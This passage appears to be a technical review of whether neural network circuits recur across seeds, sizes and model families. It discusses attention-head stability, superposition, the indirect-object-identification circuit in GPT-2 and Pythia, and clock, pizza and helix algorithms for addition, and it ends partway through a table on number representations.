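How well attention heads agree between seeds depends on the kind of correspondence being measured. Trott distinguishes five kinds and tested two of them, timing and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He gave each Pythia model sentences from ten English stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. For each run, he then tracked the highest share among the heads over the course of training.

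Timing was very consistent. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended more to the preceding token.

These correlations are easier to obtain than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Most of Trott's 16 checkpoints also fell within the first 1,000 steps, at intervals that kept doubling, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 900 would appear to have formed together. The data do show that the heads form within the same short stretch of a long training run. Trott's nine seeds included the two that later became outliers at 410 million parameters, and he reports no exception for them.

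Position was much less consistent. Only a head's layer can be compared between runs, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary: swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model unchanged. Even the layer varied between seeds. In the smallest model, the head appeared in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and across all sizes the strongest one-back attention tended only loosely to occur around the middle layers. A researcher who finds such a head in one run can therefore predict roughly when another run will develop one, but will have to search for where it is.

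Trott argues that, of the five correspondences, only a shared function is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. The other four are additional evidence and help describe how circuits with the same function differ.

A head may attend to the preceding word for many reasons. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) describes heads that help identify the sense of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". One head in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model directed 76% of its attention from the ambiguous word to the disambiguating word. Removing the heads that did this made the model worse at telling the senses apart. But these heads were sensitive to the disambiguating word's position and part of speech, whereas several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were more robust to such changes. Two heads with the same attention pattern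 on ordinary phrases can therefore differ in how general their function is.

### How closely heads match

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared every head in a model instead of choosing one type. They trained 1,210 small transformers in 26 designs, with 50 seeds for most designs and five for the two largest, which were the size of GPT-2 small. The designs varied in depth, number of heads, optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights during training), and whether they included neurons.

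The team matched heads through their attention-score matrices. Such a matrix has a row and a column for each token in a prompt, and each entry is the share of attention that one token's position gives to another. Because the rows and columns are tokens, the matrices of two models are directly comparable without any rotation. The score for a head comes from four steps:

1. Take the head's matrix for a prompt, write it out as one long vector, and compute its cosine similarity with the vector of a head in the same layer of another run.
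2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the designs with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

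The choice of optimizer also affected how stable heads were. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable, so the team compared Adam, a standard optimizer, with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in deeper models and in models without neurons, while accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. Two laboratories could therefore train equally good models whose heads are easier or harder to match because they used different optimizers.

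Even unrelated heads get similarity scores well above zero, because attention shares are never negative and a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over every token so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali's team found that stability dropped sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. But some of the drop would occur even if the heads were equally alike at every length, because the similarity between unrelated heads also falls as prompts get longer.

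The comparison between layers has a similar problem. Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to the other heads in their own layer. Heads in early and late layers resemble each other more, so a head there can closely match one in another run without having a true counterpart. Some of the middle-layer dip in similarity between runs may therefore reflect greater variety among the heads. A baseline like Gurnee's would help separate this effect from a real difference in how consistently heads recur across runs.

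The team also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to do more damage, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the tendency is real, some of the most important heads are also among the hardest to match across seeds.

Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since different heads' outputs could add up to similar totals. However, they scored each head by cosine similarity and the residual stream by CKA, which compares whole layers and ignores rotation. The two scores are not on a common scale, so the difference between them does not measure how much more stable the stream is.

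### Whether superposition hides the overlap

The low neuron counts may reflect how models store features rather than which features they have. As in the earlier example of the two rotated neurons, models can hold identical information and share no neurons. Superposition makes this more likely, because each model may arrange the same features differently across its neurons.

The arithmetic from that example also applies to features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) point out in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that a neuron for a single feature has a correlation of at most 1/√n with a neuron that mixes n independent features equally. With four features this limit is 0.50, so Gurnee's test would reject the match even before subtracting the baseline.

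They then trained pairs of toy networks, differing only by seed, to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, but almost every neuron's mix of shared features had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. When they trained SAEs on both networks and compared latents instead, the correlation rose close to 1. With 8 neurons, comparing latents lowered the correlation, probably because the two networks had learned partly different features.

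Superposition can also lower CKA, even though CKA ignores rotation. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that store the same n features in m neurons, each in its own random arrangement. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, CKA is about m/(m + n). With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, two networks with identical features would score 0.11. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress their features less.

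These results show that low overlap is compatible with identical features. They don't establish whether real language models have identical features, and tests on trained networks have given mixed results. Longon's team compared image classifiers that differed only by seed and found that SAEs improved the one-to-one match in three of the four layers they tested and worsened it in the other. They caution that an SAE might create new similarities instead of uncovering existing ones. Liu and colleagues found that SAE latents usually predicted another image model's activations better than raw activations did. But they trained each pair of SAEs jointly to share one set of latents, which favours agreement.

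The directions of neurons are not entirely arbitrary. If they were, a search for matching neurons would be meaningless. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), image networks trained from different seeds matched better neuron by neuron than they did after a random rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports the same for pairs of Pythia models. Before training, the original axes' average advantage over rotated ones was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps, long after the one-back heads had formed, and the advantage kept growing until the end of training.

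Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that image networks do not converge on a single set of axes, even when very wide. When they froze a few early layers so that these were identical in both networks, the remaining neurons became much more alike. This suggests that part of the mismatch between seeds begins as small differences in the early layers, which later layers build on.

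The low counts are therefore good reason not to expect a particular neuron to exist in another model, but weak evidence that the models compute differently. For attention heads, rotation cannot explain a mismatch between attention-score matrices, because their rows and columns are the same tokens in every run. But two runs might split the same function among several heads in different ways, and matching heads one at a time would miss this. For neurons, a fair test in language models has to compare features rather than individual neurons, but SAEs, the usual tool for finding features, recover different latents when trained on the same model with different seeds.

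## The name-choosing circuit in models of different sizes

A circuit could recur in another model with different heads carrying out the same steps. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two people receives something. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict Mary, the name that appears only once.

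### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this task. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averaged 3.56, meaning the model typically gave the correct name about 35 times the probability of the other.

They found the circuit by path patching. The model runs on a normal sentence, but the experimenter replaces what one head sends to a chosen destination with what it sends on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls, that connection was carrying information the task needs. Working backwards from the output, the team identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, most of which contribute to one of three steps:

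1. **Detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both record where the first "John" was.
2. **Suppress it.** At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and steer the next group of heads away from John. They pass on both the name and its position, and the position has more effect.
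3. **Copy the other name.** Name-mover heads now attend mostly to Mary, and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to.

Here the induction heads mainly supply a position rather than predict the next token.

Two other groups of heads make the circuit harder to interpret. Negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower that name's score, which makes the model less confident in the right answer. Backup name movers do little until the ordinary name movers are removed, then take over their role. When the team removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so a small effect from ablation does not show that a head is unimportant.

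With every head outside the circuit held at its average activation, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But the account is incomplete. The team searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09. They also left the neurons largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task without the neuron blocks after the first layer. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of these did not attend to either name.

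### Finding circuits by attribution patching

Path patching every connection by hand would take too long for a study of many models at many stages of training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, wanted to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens. They used a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection through which the output of one head or neuron block reaches a later one. The method has four steps:

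1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that reverses the answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.
2. Record the activation each edge carries on the normal prompt, z, and on the corrupted one, z′.
3. Estimate how much the loss L would change if z′ replaced z, using the gradient: ΔL ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z.
4. Rank the edges by the size of this estimate, and search for the smallest set of top edges that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carry corrupted activations.

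The estimate saves time because a few passes through the model estimate the effect of every edge. But it can be wrong when it uses the gradient at a single point. Suppose the model's score depends on an edge as min(z, 1), where z is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing z would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over points between the normal and corrupted values. In the example, the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct effect, −1.

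Hanna and colleagues also showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. The 80% threshold guards against this, but a circuit could pass it and still be incomplete, for example by leaving out all the backup heads.

### What persists in the Pythia models

Tigges's team studied four tasks. The last column of the table shows the correlation between a model's size and the number of heads and neuron blocks in its circuit.

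| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | John and Mary at the store | Mary | 0.72 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | 0.90 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | 0.72 |

The positive correlations suggest that larger models use larger circuits, but the evidence is weak. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the greater-than task does.

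Models of different sizes learned each task after training on similar amounts of text. Name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as or just before the models began choosing the right name. Larger models did not always learn this faster. Models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned to choose names more slowly than the mid-sized models did, though the team measured only the behaviour of these two models, not their circuits.

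The heads that performed the tasks changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series (such as Friday after Thursday), weakened late in training while a head in layer 11 took over its role. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

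Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same by measuring how much of the effect at each step of the name-choosing circuit came from heads of the expected type. They tested models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned the task. The heads that directly affect the output accounted for more than 70% of the effect at their step, and the shares at the other two steps were generally above 50%. All three shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The clearest difference between sizes was that the circuit included duplicate-token heads in the larger models but not in the 160-million-parameter model.

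These measurements are stronger evidence that the models use broadly similar algorithms than that they use identical ones. When the expected types of head account for 50% of the effect, heads of unknown type account for the other half. The output measure also combines two types of head, so it could stay the same if one type contributed more and the other less. At the earliest step, a head counted as the expected type if its induction or duplicate-token score was merely above average, although the team also inspected attention patterns by hand.

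The second type of head in the output measure is the copy-suppression head, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) identified in *Copy Suppression*. It attends to earlier tokens that the model already strongly predicts and lowers their scores. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score of the correct name, so they hurt performance. In Pythia, both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads mainly lower the score of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer, so they help. The heads perform the same function in both families but have opposite effects on the task, so a researcher who relied on the GPT-2 result would wrongly expect Pythia to improve without them.

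### The same task in larger models

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) argues that tracing circuits head by head has not carried over to larger models. He instead looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that the task depends on. He studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 32B and three sizes of GPT-2, and extracted directions at the repeated name and at the last token. Together these directions made up at most 4.8% of the stream's width in any model.

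Schiffman then tested the directions on new names and sentence frames. Keeping only these directions at the two positions preserved the right answer in all six models, and reversing the activations along them at either position made the models choose the other name. Removing them at both positions lowered performance to between 0.53 and 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three larger models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so some of the information they use probably reaches the output by other routes.

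The best evidence for a shared algorithm comes from the link between the two positions. Schiffman fitted a linear map that predicts the activations at the last token from those at the repeated name. He then replaced the activations at the repeated name with those from a sentence in which the other name repeats. On average, a model's own map explained 77% of the resulting change at the last token. A map borrowed from another model explained 60%, and a borrowed map with scrambled alignment explained almost none of it. Borrowing a map requires access to both models' internals, because the map must be translated between their coordinates. The result also doesn't show which heads perform the computation in each model.

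Subject-verb agreement was simpler. In each of the six models, a single direction controlled whether the model gave a higher probability to a singular or a plural verb. On the same prompts, positions along these directions correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

Tests that count heads show larger differences between families. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads one at a time, most important first, until the logit difference on the name task had fallen by 80%.

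| Model | Heads removed | Layer of most important head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 0 |

Venkatesh attributes the contrast to grouped-query attention, which Qwen 2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several heads share some of their weights to save memory. But the sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, because disabling one shared component in these Qwen models affects six or seven heads at once. Another reason for caution is that the most important head in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0, the first layer. A head there could detect a repeated name but could not carry out the later steps, so removing it may break something that the whole circuit needs. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and tokenizer.

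In Pythia, the number of heads removed does not rise with model size, whereas the circuits Tigges found tended to grow with size. The two results are compatible because breaking a behaviour can take far fewer heads than reproducing it.

The circuit found can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, some circuits found with one form of the name-choosing sentence reproduced the behaviour less well on other forms. Two research teams could therefore find different circuits in the same model just because they used different templates.

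### Tasks that small models cannot do

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. This limits what researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Small models often fail the tasks on which people most want to understand large models, which leaves no small-model circuit to study.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, which had to answer multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. Chinchilla scored 68%, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller models also failed an artificial version of the task that required no factual knowledge.

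The team found 45 heads and neuron blocks that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter's score. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the correct option's label and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. On ordinary questions, the team could compress the information these heads use to choose a label into three dimensions without harming the heads' performance. They suspected that these dimensions encoded an option's place in the list.

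This explanation was only partly right. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did poorly on that version of the task anyway. The methods for locating components worked at 70 billion parameters, but Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain what the components compute.

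They suspected that the skill appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is inherently hard. If so, another developer's small model could learn the skill from different data, and parameter count alone would not reliably predict which circuits a model has.

### One training recipe or several

All the Pythia models share an architecture, a dataset and a training setup. Tigges's team suggest that the shared data may explain why models of different sizes learned tasks at similar times, since each model was trained on the same patterns equally often. Agreement among the models is evidence about the effect of size when these factors are fixed, but it is much weaker evidence about models from different companies.

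Some circuits recur in models trained with different recipes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes a circuit in Qwen 2.5 in which one group of heads identifies which of several hidden contexts produced the current sequence, and induction heads use this to predict the next token. The main findings also held in Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen 3 models with at most about 3 billion parameters.

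Wilam (*What, Where, and How*, 2026) compared two models of similar size from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 programming concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. For each concept, such as a for loop, he wrote prompts that all contained it but varied in other ways, and kept the neurons that were active on every prompt. He then discarded neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared outside its normal role, for example in a comment. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the concept rather than the word.

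Broadly the same concepts had the most specific circuitry in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But concept-specific activity peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek.

Wilam also measured how far each model reuses neurons between equivalent Python and Rust constructs. The table shows the fraction shared.

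| Construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 0.525 | 0.340 |
| Branching | 0.517 | 0.271 |
| Return | 0.503 | 0.177 |
| Type definition | 0.434 | 0.146 |
| Loop control | 0.330 | 0.289 |
| Module import | 0.250 | 0.129 |
| Function definition | 0.149 | 0.038 |

The order is similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of about 0.79, though loop control is fifth in DeepSeek and second in Qwen. The amounts differ much more, with DeepSeek sharing 1.94 times as much on average. Part of this gap could come from the measurement, because Wilam used the same activation threshold for both models and one may have larger activations. He tested removing neurons only in Qwen on Python, where four of the seven concepts he reports gave clear results. A ranking from one of these two models is a reasonable first guess about the other, but a researcher would have to measure the layers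 and the amount of sharing again.

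## Addition circuits in small networks and language models

Researchers have come closer to writing out an exact circuit for addition than for any other task. Much of the work uses modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and equations can describe how they compute the answer, so researchers can compare two networks step by step.

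### The clock algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some of them used an algorithm that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in a similar network. On a twelve-hour clock, it works like this:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
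2. **Add the angles.** The identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y give (0.5, 0.87). This is the point at 60°, or two o'clock.
3. **Score every candidate answer.** The score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the result. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

For a general modulus p, the angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 winds around the circle. The score for candidate c is

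Q(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

With p = 59 and k = 1, the candidates next to the right answer score 0.994, so a little noise could change the network's output. Networks avoid this by using several frequencies and adding up the scores. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for example, the right answer totals 3 and no wrong answer totals more than 1.94.

### The pizza algorithm

The second step of the clock multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on another position. Zhong's team also trained networks whose attention was fixed and equal for every input, and these networks learned a different method.

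A pizza network starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210° and halfway from the centre to the edge. The average for 1 and 1 is on the edge at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and both averages lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has such a line, and the network computes which line is nearest to the average, much like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices a topping is on.

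Doubling the angle makes the two ends of a line equivalent, since 210° and 30° both become 60°. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary neurons can easily compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

Q(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the average, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then the centre. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs 3 and 9 and 2 and 8 both average to the centre, although their sums are 0 and 10. A pizza network therefore needs other frequencies for the pairs on which one frequency fails.

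The two algorithms should give different results on several tests. Zhong's team measured how the score responds to small changes in each number's embedding, the vector the network stores for it. A pizza network responds identically to changes in either embedding because it uses only their average. The team also measured what share of the overall variation in the right answer's score occurs among pairs with the same difference a − b. This share should be small for a pizza network and larger for a clock network. Finally, they reduced the embeddings to their three main circles.

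| Test | Fixed attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of responses to the two embeddings | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation left when a − b is fixed | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the first network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula also explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

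When the team varied how much of the learned attention a network kept, the algorithm that networks usually learned changed sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased. In wider networks, this change occurred at a higher level of attention. Some networks may combine the two algorithms. All of these networks were perfectly accurate, whichever algorithm they used.

The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the team's test for circular embeddings. The test was strict, so some networks that failed may have had nearly circular embeddings, but others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

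### Other groups and other seeds

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, turning a clock hand by nine hours and then by five has the same effect as turning it by two. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, S₅, in which the order of the two operations can change the result.

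In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way. The network turns the operations a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. The sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Multiplying two of them produces the angle-sum identities, and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

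Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which are basic ways to turn its operations into matrices. For modular addition, different frequencies correspond to different representations. S₅ has six representations besides a trivial one. The simplest of the six, the sign representation, records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. A network can use any combination of representations that distinguishes all the operations.

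Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, using four seeds for each, and found their algorithm in all of them. They then trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only by seed. Most often these networks learned two representations, typically the sign and one with 4 × 4 matrices, but some learned more, and which ones they learned varied. None learned the largest representation, which has 6 × 6 matrices. The sign representation consistently appeared first, but the others did not appear strictly in order of size. Transformers learned fewer representations than networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

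The team concluded that the results support weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, but not strong universality, in which they share particular features and circuits. In terms of Olah's "periodic table", a researcher could know every element and still not know which ones a given network contains.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six objects but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that nearly every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which sorted the reorderings into classes called cosets. One such class contains all the reorderings that put object 1 in position 5. In a typical neuron, the contributions from the two inputs cancel if and only if their combined effect belongs to a certain class, so the network can rule out that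 class when the neuron is active. The positions of the objects determine the answer, so the network never has to multiply matrices.

The two teams interpreted the same kind of network so differently partly because their descriptions overlap mathematically. Any quantity that depends only on where a reordering sends one object is a constant plus a combination of entries from one of the 4 × 4 representations. That representation would therefore explain much of the activity in a network of coset neurons, and this kind of result was a large part of the evidence for matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues warn that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

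Chughtai's team measured the variation between seeds from the representations visible in the networks' outputs, so the result holds whichever account of the neurons is right.

### One algorithm or a coarser description

The networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* share a method but differ in its components, while those in *The Clock and the Pizza* also differ in method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one replace a large modular sum with several smaller ones. For instance, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10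 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

The theorem provides no such shortcut for a prime modulus like 59, which can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken's team propose that networks use an approximate version. At frequency 17, neighbouring numbers on the circle are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. A neuron that responds most to 0 therefore also responds strongly to 7, 14, 52 and 45. At frequency 3, neighbours are 20 apart, and the set is 0, 20, 40, 39 and 19. Only 0 is in both sets. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and the network combines these sets by adding up scores.

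The team assume that each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five random frequencies are enough for at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. When the modulus is 590, seven are enough.

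The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, replacing neurons' inputs with fitted waves usually preserved perfect accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. With a composite modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

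One exception is the simplest type of network, which has a single layer of neurons and no learned embeddings. It learns about n/2 frequencies for a modulus of n, far more than the theory requires. Adding layers or learned embeddings reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Part of this universality comes from describing the circuits more coarsely. The algorithm allows any sufficiently large set of random frequencies, so networks trained from different seeds can have different frequencies and still count as the same. The description also treats the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one procedure. McCracken's team compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whichever data structure a programmer uses. But the shared description leaves out differences in implementation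 that can matter, such as the pizza's weakness on opposite numbers, which follows from its particular method.

The description is still more than a relabelling, because its predictions could have failed. Neurons in a network that memorised every pair would not follow simple waves, and the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus. The abstract algorithm alone is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will learn, but not which frequencies it will learn or which pairs will be hardest for it.

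Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, arguing that the clock and pizza networks barely differ. They downloaded a trained example of each from Zhong's team and grouped neurons by frequency to examine their inputs together. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, which is the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. A clock would have put the points on the circle itself. The team conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

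The team did find a different shape in networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. These networks keep the two circles separate, and together the circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The team place both shapes in one class because adding the coordinates of the two circles turns the torus into the disc. This grouping again makes the networks look more alike by discarding a difference. A shared shape at the neurons' inputs also does not by itself explain why the clock and pizza networks scored so differently on Zhong's tests, which measured the networks' outputs.

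### How language models represent numbers

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and their sums do not wrap around as they do in modular addition. But Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, still found circular representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively.

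"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" approximates the residual stream at a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair repeats every T numbers, so the pair with T = 10 tracks the last digit and the pair with T = 2 tracks whether the number is even. Together with the linear term a, these pairs place the numbers on a generalised helix.

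To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual activations. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the result does not come just from having nine adjustable parameters.

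Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the rest of the circuit in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. All three models have a helix for a + b at the last token, which they take as strong evidence that all three use the clock algorithm.

This evidence does not rule out the pizza algorithm, which also produces the cosine and sine of the summed angle, scaled by the factor that depends on a − b. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they say the clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must need extra steps to combine them.

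Periodic number representations appear in a wide range of models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for periodic patterns in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 and found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These systems included Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several models without standard attention, and older methods that only assign a vector to each word. The same periods also appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

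That last result makes the periods weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since word counts do not perform arithmetic. Fu's team therefore added a stricter test of whether a simple linear classifier can predict a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance. All the models in the table have the three periods.

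| Model and training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, normal text | 0.85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent model), normal text | 0.78 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent model), normal text | about 0 |
| Transformer, at most one number per sequence | 0.45 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 0.29 |
| Transformer, each number replaced by a random one | about 0 |

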